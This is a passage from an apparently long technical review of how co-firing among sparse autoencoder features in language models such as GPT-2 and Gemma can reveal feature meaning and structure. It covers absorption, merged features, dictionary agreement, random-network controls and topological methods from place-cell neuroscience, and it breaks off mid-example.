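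One cluster in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has eight features. Seven of them each fire on a different day of the week, and the eighth fires alongside each of the seven. An analyst who looked only at the text that activates the eighth most strongly, which is mainly about Tuesdays, would mistake it for a second Tuesday feature. Its role becomes clear only from how it fires with the others. When it fires with the Friday feature, the token is "Friday" without a leading space, which GPT-2 treats as a different token from the usual one.

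Another cluster, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a feature for "some of" and one for "all of", and both fire on "most of". The phrase tends to be one like "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and one like "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. Recording only whether each feature fires would lose this distinction.

In both clusters, the features combine to describe one thing. Clarke and colleagues think that other features fire together because the text is ambiguous. A cluster in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "how", with different features for questions ("How did you guys meet?"), degree ("how difficult this issue is") and manner. Several of them fire at once on a phrase like "how I train you", which could be a question or part of a statement. A cluster in Gemma-2-2b similarly divides possessives into those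 of named people or groups, unnamed people such as "the sellers", and things, with mixtures in between. Features that fire together for this reason are closer to alternative readings than to parts of one description. The counts alone don't distinguish the two cases, so an analyst relying on them could wrongly label the "how" features as parts of one meaning.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features that were active for the noun alone. If each feature stood for one property, the noun's features should stay active and the adjective should add more. This suggests that features do not combine as neatly as the quantity phrases do. Texts that share many active features tend to be related in meaning, but the overlaps match human categories no better than the model's ordinary activations do.

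Clarke and colleagues based their labels on the tokens and passages on which the features fired and on the tokens that each feature promotes. Without this information, the weekday cluster would be just a star, with one feature in the centre and seven around it. The same layer of GPT-2 Small has similar stars for months, for British and American spellings, for words ending in "-ist" and "-ism", and for pairs like "German" and "Germans", so the star shape doesn't identify the subject. The number of points, such as seven for a week, isn't a reliable guide either, because clusters can be incomplete. The months cluster has no feature for May, although the dictionary contains one that isn't linked to any other feature. Similarly, a cluster for number words in Gemma-2-2b covers "two" to "ten" but omits "one", possibly because of an SAE error called feature absorption.

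Same-token co-firing also fell as the dictionaries grew from 768 features to 49,152. Part of this fall is due to the number of possible pairs, which rose from about 295,000 in the smallest dictionary to 1.2 billion in the largest. Only about 30 features fire on each token in the larger dictionaries, making 435 pairs, so the average pair fires together less often. But pairs that exceeded the rate expected by chance also became less common, and the clusters became smaller. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary might have to describe a red circle with separate features for "red" and "circle", while a large one can have a single feature for "red circle". If so, some links between features would disappear just because the dictionary was larger.

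### Modules within a single prompt

These clusters might be a by-product of the dictionaries, with no role in what the model does. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of co-firing features by intervening on them.

They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three completed examples for other countries. In each layer they kept the features that were among the five strongest on any token. They then linked features in adjacent layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of that one prompt. After removing features that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, they were left with separate groups of linked features, which they called components. For most prompts, only a few components had much effect on the output when the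 researchers switched them off.

Two features can easily pass a correlation threshold of 0.9 on a short prompt. If both fire only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1. A component for China may therefore consist largely of features that fire on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt.

The interventions are more impressive. Switching off the China component stopped the model from answering "Beijing", and its top answers became other capitals, starting with Madrid. Switching off the component for capital cities made "the", "China" and "Beijing" the most likely next words. Switching off one component and amplifying another could also, for example, make the model answer a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. The table shows how often this worked on average.

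| Task | Changing the country or word | Changing the question | Changing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For the country facts, using only the most influential feature instead of the whole component gave 83, 83 and 75 per cent. So a group of co-firing features can work better than its best member alone, at least for facts like these. The method mostly failed for verbs, where the questions included finding a synonym or the past tense.

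Deng and colleagues knew which component was about China because they had written the prompts and could see how the component affected the answers. They first tried to identify components from a language model's existing descriptions of their features, but these were often unreliable. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" had features described as being about Scotland. The final choice of components was partly manual. An analyst with only the firings could find the components and notice that some recur, such as the China component, which was identical in the prompts about China's capital and currency. But the analyst wouldn't know that this component was about a country or that it affected the output.

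### How the window changes the result

Which features fire together depends on the window, the stretch of text within which two firings count as joint. Suppose the features for Monday and Tuesday each fire in 200 of 10,000 blocks of text, and 100 of those blocks are shared. They would share about 4 by chance, so they fire together 25 times as often as expected. Yet they never fire on the same token, because no word names both days. On single tokens, the Monday feature's closest partner might be the one that marks a missing space. Both results are correct. Sharing blocks indicates that the two days come up in the same passages, whereas a feature that fires on the same token as the Monday feature indicates something else that is true of the word "Monday".

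Luo and colleagues used a window between these two, counting how often one feature fires within 16 tokens of another. In Pythia-160M, a small model, they show three groups of six features, about sport, clinical studies and family. Features in the same group fire near each other far more often than by chance, while features from different groups rarely do. They picked these groups to illustrate different topics, so the examples don't indicate how many of the dictionary's features form such groups. In a more systematic test, a passage on one subject was joined to a new document on either the same or a different subject, and the groups of co-firing features followed the subject. The subjects came from the labels of a set of exam questions.

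Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) directly compared windows of different sizes in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They ran a Gemma model on a biology textbook and computed the Jaccard similarity of features over sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Features linked by co-firing tended to belong to the same chapter, and counting over paragraphs and sentences gave the best match with the book's structure. This fits Ruge's warning about counting over whole documents, since a feature counts as present in a chapter if it fires in even one sentence.

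However, Winnicki and colleagues used only features that seemed specific to biology. They chose these by comparing the biology book with textbooks on history and geology, and judged them partly from written descriptions and example sentences. One criterion for the first shortlist was that a feature should be concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, so some of the match with the chapters may come from the selection. They filtered the features because many of those that fire in any text respond to punctuation, formatting and other generic patterns, and would crowd the graph. The analyst would have to start with all the features. Discarding the most frequent ones would probably remove some of the generic ones, but the analyst has no second book to compare with and couldn't check whether the rest were about biology.

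### Joint firing without a shared subject

Features can also fire in the same documents without being related in meaning. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for such pairs to find hidden biases in collections of text. It uses a dictionary of 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B and counts a feature as present if it fires anywhere in a document. It ranks pairs of features by normalised PMI, then discards pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". The remaining pairs often fire together for a less obvious reason.

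To test the tool, Jiang and colleagues hid 10 artificial texts among 990 from the Pile. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed the rules of baseball in slang, and some expressed conservative economic opinions in academic language. The tool found all three combinations, whereas a language model that read the same documents found them only some of the time. In 5,000 real internet comments, features for offensive language fired together with features for race, gender and religion. In 5,000 documents from the Pile, features for questions and answers fired together with features for software, because many of the documents came from the question-and-answer websites of Stack Exchange.

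In the data used to train a model called Tulu-3, features for mathematics in the prompts tended to appear with features for "hope" in the responses. Many responses to mathematical problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", and Tulu-3 learned to use it too, even on some programming questions. The features share no subject, but they fired together because of a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data.

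A language model wrote the labels from phrases on which each feature did and did not fire. Without the labels, the tool could still rank pairs by normalised PMI, but it couldn't discard obvious pairs like "dog" and "pet" and keep surprising ones like "Croatian" and "emoji". A larger and more varied record might help, since most Croatian text has no emojis and most emojis appear in other text. But if the only Croatian documents in the record are full of emojis, and few others are, the two features will have almost the same firing pattern.

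Even within a single field, firing patterns need not follow topics. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) groups mathematical problems by which features they activate, so it clusters the rows of the firing record instead of the columns. The clusters matched the data set's own topic labels poorly. Only 11 per cent of problems belonged to the most common topic in their cluster, a measure called purity. Some clusters concentrated on topics such as group theory or integration, but the clusters also differed in problem format, solution length and amount of notation. An analyst who assumed that every cluster was a topic would have mislabelled many of them.

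### Dictionary features as topics

If counts over whole documents reflect topics fairly often, that might be because the features are themselves something like topics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for this view. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of a few themes. In the best-known version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each theme is a list of word probabilities. To produce a word, the model picks a theme from the document's mixture, then a word from that theme.

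Girrbach and Akata replace the words with small vectors. Each theme k has a direction dₖ, and a document's embedding, which is a single vector that represents the whole document, is the sum of many small steps along the directions of its themes, plus random noise. Let aₖ be the total length of the steps along direction dₖ. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and large totals are exponentially less likely than small ones, then the most probable totals for an embedding x are those that minimise

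‖x − Σ aₖdₖ‖² / 2σ² + β Σ aₖ,

where β sets how quickly the probability falls. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the training objective of a sparse autoencoder whose directions have length one, with λ = 2σ²β. An SAE's firing strengths can therefore be read as the amounts of each theme in a document.

The derivation assumes that, given a document's mixture, the amounts of different themes vary independently. It penalises each theme separately, so two themes that often appear together get the same penalty as two that never do. The argument supports treating a single feature as a theme, but it doesn't predict which themes will co-occur. It also applies to document embeddings, whereas most of the dictionaries discussed here describe single tokens. This difference may be why Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are poorly suited to controlling a model, while Deng and colleagues used one feature to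 change answers about countries in 83 per cent of cases.

The themes are fairly coherent. Girrbach and Akata tested them on five collections of text by showing a language model five of a theme's top words and one word from another theme, then asking it to pick out the intruder. With 50 themes, the model chose correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for themes from the best rival method and about 17 per cent for random guessing.

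Both the names and the number of themes in this test depended on text. The SAEs had 3,072 features each, and the researchers learned a list of associated words for every feature by comparing its strengths with the text of the documents. For images, they used captions written by another model. They then merged features whose words had similar meanings, without using co-firing, until 50 were left. Without the text, they would have had 3,072 numbered themes and a strength for each in every document, which is a firing record with documents as its rows.

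## Does co-firing reflect the model, the text or the dictionary?

Suppose two features fire together 25 times as often as they would by chance. The text could be the reason, if the things they respond to tend to appear together regardless of the model. The model could be the reason, if it has learned to activate one feature when the text mentions only the other's subject. The dictionary could also be the reason, because an SAE divides the model's activations into features, and a different division would change which features fire together.

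How much the source of a co-firing pattern matters depends on what determines a feature's meaning. A pattern that comes entirely from the text is still useful evidence if a feature means whatever it covaries with in the text, but it may mislead if the meaning depends on how the model uses the feature. A pattern that the dictionary creates can mislead in either case.

### Networks that have learned nothing

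Replacing a model's weights with random numbers is one way to test how much of the co-firing comes from the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on several kinds of random copy. Some copies were entirely random, while others kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any further processing.

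For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a label based on text that activated the feature. It then used the label to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens in other passages. For the largest Pythia model, the random copies scored about as well as the trained model, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the token embeddings in the trained model with random vectors, using a new one each time a token appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. Features can therefore get good labels because the input carries consistent information about words, even if the network has learned nothing.

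A possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word or subject is absent from most of it. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists how strongly each property is present. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE could still find the same properties. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and in small experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can make activations look even sparser. They leave open whether this effect matters more than the sparsity already in the text.

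The features did differ in how many distinct tokens they fired on. Those from random copies tended to fire on only one or a few, while those in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract than a word.

Heap and colleagues did not count which features fired together, so their results bear on co-firing only indirectly. But a feature that fires on a single word stands in for that word. If most features in a random network are like this, counting joint firings over blocks of 256 tokens, as Li and colleagues did, is much the same as counting which words share a block. Computer code uses different words from parliamentary debates, so clusters for code and English text would probably appear in a random network too. The random network probably would not reproduce the agreement that Li and colleagues found between those clusters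 and the decoder directions, because nothing in a fully random network would make the directions for "goalkeeper" and "penalty" similar.

The result on single tokens is harder to predict. The SAEs in this experiment were built to fire 32 features per token, which makes 496 pairs on every token whether or not the network has learned anything. Some co-firing therefore comes from the design, and only a count on a random network would show how much of it looks like meaningful structure.

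### How absorption removes a link

The dictionary can also hide a connection that is present in both the text and the model. Suppose 300 of 10,000 tokens refer to animals, and 100 of those 300 refer to dogs. The model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular unit vectors, **a** and **d**, and its activation on a dog token is **a** + **d**. In an SAE with one feature for each direction, both features would fire on all 100 dog tokens.

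This description is correct, but it doesn't have the lowest penalty. Each feature fires with a strength of 1 on a dog token, so the penalty is 2λ. Suppose training turns the dog feature's decoder direction halfway towards the animal direction, to (**a** + **d**)/√2. The dog feature can then reconstruct the whole activation by itself with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, as long as the animal feature doesn't fire on dogs. An encoder vector of **a** − **d** for the animal feature ensures this, because its product with the activation is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. The SAE still reconstructs every activation perfectly, and the penalty on dog tokens is 29 per cent lower.

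This is feature absorption, and it changes the record as follows:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens with the "animal" feature | 300 | 200 |
| Tokens with the "dog" feature | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens with both | 100 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| PMI | 5.1 bits | minus infinity |

The record no longer shows the strongest conceptual link. In only 10,000 tokens, a count of zero would not look suspicious, because features this rare can fail to coincide by chance. In the full record of ten million tokens, the analyst would expect 2,000 joint firings by chance and would easily notice their absence. But that absence would suggest that the two features exclude each other, as Monday and Tuesday do.

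Second-order similarity would only partly solve this problem. Both features might fire near features for fur, feeding and vets, so the analyst could reasonably conclude that they stand for two kinds of the same thing. That describes their firing fairly, since the animal feature now means "animals other than dogs". But the evidence that the model treats dogs as animals is now in the dog feature's decoder direction, which the analyst cannot see.

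Absorption can be partial. The animal feature may still fire weakly on some dogs, and a record that includes firing strengths might preserve a trace of the link. A threshold that discards weak firings, like the one Li and colleagues used, could remove that trace.

A similar gap appears in dictionaries trained on real data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the best feature for inputs beginning with "a" fired on every input beginning with "ah" but on only 24 per cent of those beginning with "ab". The dictionary had a separate feature for "ab", whose direction included part of the direction for "a".

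### When frequent pairs merge

Absorption stops the general feature from firing on some inputs where it should. An SAE can also replace the original features altogether with features for their combinations. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using inputs that can be pictured as coloured shapes. Each was either red or blue and either a circle or a square, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed each input into two numbers, and SAEs were then trained to recover the features from those numbers.

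The SAEs mostly learned "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square" instead of the two colours and two shapes. When the colour and shape always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs found even one original feature. The combinations are arguably the natural features of data in which every input has both a colour and a shape, so Anders and colleagues also tried inputs of which 75 per cent had only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs found the original features, but many still did not.

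Merging the features greatly changes their co-firing. With the original features, red and blue would never fire together and would have a phi of −1, as would circle and square. A colour and a shape would have a phi of 0. From these values, the analyst could work out that there are two independent choices with two options each. With the merged features, exactly one fires on each input, and every pair has a phi of −0.33. "Red circle" is then as closely related to "blue square" as to "red square", and the analyst can't tell from the record that colour and shape are separate.

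This case is unusually favourable to merging because there are as many combinations as original features. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 100 combinations from 20 features, and each combination would be much rarer than its parts. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the original features in such cases. But pairs that are far more common than others in real text could still merge, particularly in a large dictionary with spare capacity.

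### Too few features per token

An SAE's designers choose how many features fire on each token, and researchers have often treated this choice as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct number and that an SAE trained with the wrong number learns the wrong features.

Their smallest experiment had five features, each present on 40 per cent of inputs, so an average input contained two. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE that could fire two features per input recovered all five. Another SAE, which could fire only 1.8 on average, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its version of each of the four features came to include part of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, each included a negative part instead. In a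 language model, a feature for French poetry might similarly acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

An experiment with 50 features shows why this happens. An average of 11 were present at a time, but the SAE could use only five of its own features per input. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, while a dictionary with exactly the right features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training favoured the wrong dictionary. When the SAE could use 18 features per input, it also learned mixtures, although many of its features were still correct.

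Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and used them in more than 100 classification tasks. The dictionaries did best when about 200 features fired per token. In many published SAEs, fewer than 100 do. In the dictionary that Li and colleagues clustered, 41 fired per token, on a layer of Gemma-2-2b for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give 200 to 250 as the best number. The comparison is rough because the two dictionaries differ in size, but at least some of the features in Li and colleagues' clusters were probably mixtures.

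Absorption weakens the link between two features, but mixing may well strengthen it. If the feature for chess has acquired part of the direction for bishops, it might also fire on a bishop in a cathedral. The dictionary would then contain a correlation from the training text, and the two features could keep firing together in new text where chess and bishops are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured mixing in the features' directions, but not how much it changes which features fire together.

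### Conditions for finding the right features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that the features a model combines, which an SAE is meant to find, can be identified under certain conditions. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from a finite set, each with positive strength. The features' directions must be nearly at right angles, and no feature can be too weak when present. "Identified" means that any other description of the data that meets the same conditions either has the same features, apart from their order and scale, or splits them into finer ones.

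The condition that matters most here is about co-occurrence. For any two features, count the tokens on which both are present and divide by the number on which the rarer one is present. The result must be well below 1/√n. With 256 true features the limit is 1/16, or about 6 per cent, and with 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. (Nobody knows n for a real language model. It is the number of features in the model's activations, which need not equal the number in the dictionary.)

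Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training method finds the true features if the features' directions are random. In a simulation with 256 features packed into 48 numbers, the share of features it recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/16.

This condition allows some co-firing well above chance. Two features that each appear on one token in 10,000 could share 1 per cent of their tokens, 100 times the rate expected by chance. But "dog" shares all of its tokens with "animal", so the theorem does not cover any pair in which one feature is a special case of the other. Some of these links would be among the most useful for working out what a feature means.

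Peng and colleagues prove a result that does cover such pairs. They consider families with one general feature and two specific ones, and show that a large enough dictionary recovers the firing patterns of all three if the family is common enough. The directions are less certain. If "animal" has strength s and "dog" has strength t, then for any number μ,

s**a** + t**d** = (s + μt)**a** + t(**d** − μ**a**).

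For positive μ, the right-hand side is a different pair of features that reconstructs the same activation and fires on exactly the same tokens. In this respect the analyst has an advantage, because the record of when features fire is more certain than their directions.

The equation also shows when absorption is possible. With s = t = 1 and μ = −1, the animal feature's strength on a dog token becomes zero, as in the example above. The proof rules this out by assuming that the strengths vary, so that "dog" is sometimes much stronger than "animal". A negative μ would then require a negative strength on some tokens, which the SAE doesn't allow. The result also depends on letting enough features fire at once.

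Nothing of this kind helps when two properties always occur together, which is the case *From Approximation to Emergence* warns about. If every animal in the text were a dog and the strengths were equal, the activations would contain only the sum **a** + **d**, and infinitely many pairs of directions have that sum. The analyst would probably have a single column for both, and so no joint firings to count.

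### How far dictionaries agree

If SAEs reliably found the true features, training one twice would give the same dictionary, with its features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector and decoder direction both closely matched those of a single feature in the other SAE. They found that 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per dictionary, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

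Some of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted when the feature fired. Its nearest equivalent in the other dictionary responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Two analysts with records from the same model and text but different dictionaries might therefore have very different lists of neighbours for a feature, and both lists could be accurate.

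Groups of features may be more stable than single features. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Papadimitriou and others in which groups of features remained much the same across training runs. If that holds generally, a cluster is safer evidence than a link between two particular features.

Peng and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The table shows how many features had close matches, judged first by direction and then by how similarly they fired on the same texts.

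| Comparison | Matched by direction | Matched by firing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in a dictionary of 4,096 that match one in every larger dictionary | 69–73% | 60–66% |
| Features shared by dictionaries of 16,384 trained on different data | 26–59% | 22–61% |

The comparison method was principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched across different training data, and usually almost none did. Similarity between the data sets therefore does not fully explain the agreement between dictionaries.

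Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs falls as dictionaries grow, while Peng and colleagues found that most features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones. These results are compatible, because a small dictionary has to concentrate on common features, whereas much of a large one consists of rare features that another run may not find. Peng and colleagues argue that a dictionary recovers the most common true features first, and in their data the more common features were more likely to persist. Paulo and Belrose similarly found that the features that fired least often had no match in any other run, although some unmatched features fired quite often. The two studies also used different criteria for a match, and Paulo and Belrose studied single tokens in language models, while Peng and colleagues studied whole texts in embedding models.

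The firing rate of feature 4,071 is not useful as evidence of what the feature means, but a high rate makes it more likely that other dictionaries contain the feature and less likely that its co-firing is an accident of one training run.

### Would a better dictionary help?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these errors come from dictionaries that are too small, too sparse or badly designed. The feature for the letter "a" supports this view. The table shows the share of inputs on which that feature fired in three of the dictionaries for Gemini Embedding 2.

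| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest dictionary had one feature for the whole group. The middle one had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general feature often did not fire when they did. The largest had both the general feature and the specific ones, which fired together. Peng and colleagues also tested place names and biological species, and on average their two largest dictionaries recovered every level of these hierarchies best.

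The largest dictionaries could also fire more features per input. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller ones fire as many, the dip in the middle disappeared. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that many SAEs fire too few features. It may also help explain why Clarke and colleagues saw less co-firing in larger dictionaries, if theirs were in the range where general features stop firing.

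Peng and colleagues used correlations in firing to extract 114,762 pairs of general and specific features from the largest Gemini dictionary. Some pairs formed chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. An analyst could find the same chains without seeing any text, but would not have the features' names.

Larger dictionaries also separate some mixtures. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had a separate feature for each. The median cosine similarity between the directions of its features for related prefixes was 0.008, compared with 0.144 in a dictionary a quarter of its size. Some of the similarity in the smaller dictionary may therefore have been due to the dictionary rather than the model.

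Another option is to change the SAE's design. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE that chooses features one at a time. It finds the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then finds the best match to what is left. On a dog token, subtracting the contribution of "animal" leaves a remainder that points towards "dog", so both features fire. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, this SAE preserved the relations within and between levels, while the standard designs did not. Absorption is still possible, because if the dictionary contained the combined direction (**a** + **d**)/√2, the SAE would choose it first and nothing would be left to match.

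Chen and colleagues' training method adjusts how often each group of features fires. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it produced more consistent features across runs than TopK, a popular design in which a fixed number of features fire per token. An older method that penalises total firing strength was even more consistent in three of four comparisons. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with this penalty agreed better across runs.

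No design so far removes all the problems. Letting more features fire reduces absorption and mixing, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments it also lowered the agreement between runs. They take this as evidence that absorption is not the main reason dictionaries differ. The strongest results for very large dictionaries come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on the token-by-token activations in the analyst's record.

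### Comparing records without reading the text

The analyst could separate some of these sources with more firing records, still without seeing any text. Someone else would run several dictionaries on the same hidden tokens and keep the rows in the same order. The analyst could then match features across dictionaries by the correlation between their columns, as Peng and colleagues did when they compared firing. A link that appeared in only one training run would probably be an accident of that run.

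Retraining with the same design would not expose absorption, because absorption would again reduce the penalty. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes, or with different numbers of active features per token, would be more useful. If a feature fired on 300 tokens in one dictionary and its closest match in another fired on only 200 of them, the analyst could look for a more specific feature that fired on the other 100.

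A record from a randomised copy of the model would help distinguish the model's influence from the text's. Links that also appeared in that record could be explained without learning, so links found only in the trained model would be better candidates for something it had learned. All of these comparisons require the rows to be the same tokens in each record. Without shared rows, features could be matched only by their relations to other features, which is much harder.

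## Can co-firing reveal the shape of what is represented?

A list of neighbours for feature 4,071 would give the analyst only the first of the three answers. The second is the structure that related features form, such as a ring, a line or a tree. The clearest evidence that co-firing can reveal this structure comes from neuroscience, where researchers have asked what they could learn about an animal's surroundings from the firing of its neurons alone.

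### Holes from overlapping place fields

Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, used simulated place cells, each of which fires in a region called its place field. Where two fields overlap, both cells fire as the animal passes through, so a record of which cells fire together shows which fields overlap, even if nobody knows where the fields are. Curto and Itskov counted cells as firing together if all of them fired well above their average rates within the same quarter of a second.

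These groups of cells make up a simplicial complex, with a point for each cell, a line for each pair that fires together and a filled triangle for each three. Suppose a rat runs round a square corridor that four fields cover. Cells 1 and 2 fire together at one corner, 2 and 3 at the next, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 1. The complex is a loop of four lines with nothing inside. In an open box, cells 1, 2 and 3 might also fire together at one spot, and cells 1, 3 and 4 at another, which adds a line between 1 and 3 and fills the loop with two triangles. For a complex that is all in one piece, with no groups larger than three and no enclosed cavities, the number of holes is

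1 − (points − lines + triangles).

This gives 1 − (4 − 4 + 0) = 1 for the corridor and 1 − (4 − 5 + 2) = 0 for the box.

The nerve theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that the complex has the same holes as the environment if the fields cover the environment and are convex. A field is convex if a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Overlaps between convex fields are also convex, so every field and every overlap has no holes. Any hole in the environment must therefore lie between fields, and it is preserved in the complex by the way the fields connect. If a single field went all the way round an obstacle, the complex would have only one point there and would miss the hole.

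Curto and Itskov tested the method on five square environments with zero to four holes. In each of 300 trials, they covered every environment with 70 randomly placed fields and simulated 50 minutes of running. A trial counted as correct only if the method found the right number of separate pieces, the right number of holes and the right values for three counts of higher-dimensional holes, so guessing would almost never succeed. To add noise, they moved a percentage of each cell's spikes to random times. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent with little noise and still very high when 5 per cent of spikes were moved. At 10 per cent, more than half of the trials were still correct.

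As a control, they also pooled cells from different environments. Every pooled set had higher-dimensional holes, which a flat floor cannot have. An impossible result like this can be a sign that the firing doesn't come from a single space. *Spatial representability of neuronal activity* develops other tests of this kind that use only spikes. But a firing record from a language model resembles the pooled cells more than cells from a single environment, since features for dates, places and grammar can all fire on the same token. An analyst would have to separate these families before counting holes.

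### Distances from shared cells

Counting holes can't distinguish a large square room from a small round one. To recover distances, Curto and Itskov treated each group of co-firing cells as a location. Two locations are neighbours if their groups differ by one cell, and the step between them is shorter when the groups share more cells. The distance between any two locations is the length of the shortest path between them. In a square box with 90 cells, the average error was 3.6% of the box's side length, which is less than a third of the average field's radius.

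The firing doesn't determine the map's overall size or orientation. Curto and Itskov rescaled the distances before measuring the error, and they used the animal's true positions to line up the map with the real box. With 120 to 140 cells, points on the aligned map were out of place by about 3 per cent of the length of the box's side.

The method also assumes that the cells code for place and rarely fire outside their fields, and that these fields are stable, convex, roughly circular and similar in size. Together the fields must cover the whole floor, and each must be smaller than any hole in it. The method also assumes the number of dimensions, because Curto and Itskov worked out the step lengths beforehand from simulated fields on a flat surface. A three-dimensional space would need different lengths.

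Some violations of these assumptions barely affect the map. A few real place cells have two fields, much as some dictionary features respond to two unrelated things. When 140 fields covered the box, up to 11 per cent of the cells could have two fields without making the map noticeably worse, because the other active cells showed which of the two places the animal was in. With 90 fields, there were not always enough other active cells, and the map got steadily worse as more cells had two fields.

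Uneven coverage is harder to correct. The method overestimates distances where fields are dense, because a path there crosses more boundaries. A dictionary with hundreds of features for a common subject and a handful for a rare one would probably distort a map of its features in the same way.

Dabaghian, Mémoli and colleagues (2012), in *A Topological Paradigm for Hippocampal Spatial Map Formation Using Persistent Homology*, argue that co-firing is better suited to showing which places connect than how far apart they are. They built the complex as a simulated rat explored and looked for holes that lasted, since most early holes vanish as the rat covers more ground. In one example, the correct number of holes appeared after 5.84 minutes. A higher firing rate or a different field size could make up for having fewer cells, but only up to a point, beyond which the map failed to form.

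### Recordings from real neurons

*Two's company, three (or more) is a simplex* describes a similar analysis of 88 recorded cells in the rat hippocampus, the part of the brain that contains place cells. The researchers used the correlation between each pair of cells but not the rat's position. They linked the most strongly correlated pairs first, then gradually added weaker links, counting the holes of each dimension at each step. The counts resembled those for random points in ordinary space whose links weaken with distance. They were very different from the counts obtained after shuffling the same correlations among the pairs.

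The pattern was similar in REM sleep, when the rat was not moving through space. Curto, Giusti and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise correlation graphs from hippocampal population activity have highly non-random*, also found it during exploration, wheel running and sleep. They then gave random patterns of activity to a simulated network that strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. The same structure emerged, although the patterns did not stand for places. A low-dimensional shape in the correlations is therefore weak evidence that the cells represent space.

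It is also uncertain which shape the recordings show. *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience* applies the same kind of analysis to recorded cells and concludes that the geometry is hyperbolic, meaning that the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as in a branching tree. The analysis uses only the ranking of the correlations, which protects it from many measurement distortions, but a good fit to one geometry does not rule out untested ones.

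### Why the months form a circle

Word counts can also reveal shapes. In their 2026 work on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues counted how often words occurred within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia. They scored pairs of months by how often the two occur together relative to chance, and found that the score depends mainly on the interval between the months. January and February, for example, have about the same score as November and December. This dependence on the interval is enough to place the months on a circle.

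A version with four seasons is easy to check by hand. Suppose each season scores 3 with itself, 1 with the seasons on either side and 0 with the opposite one:

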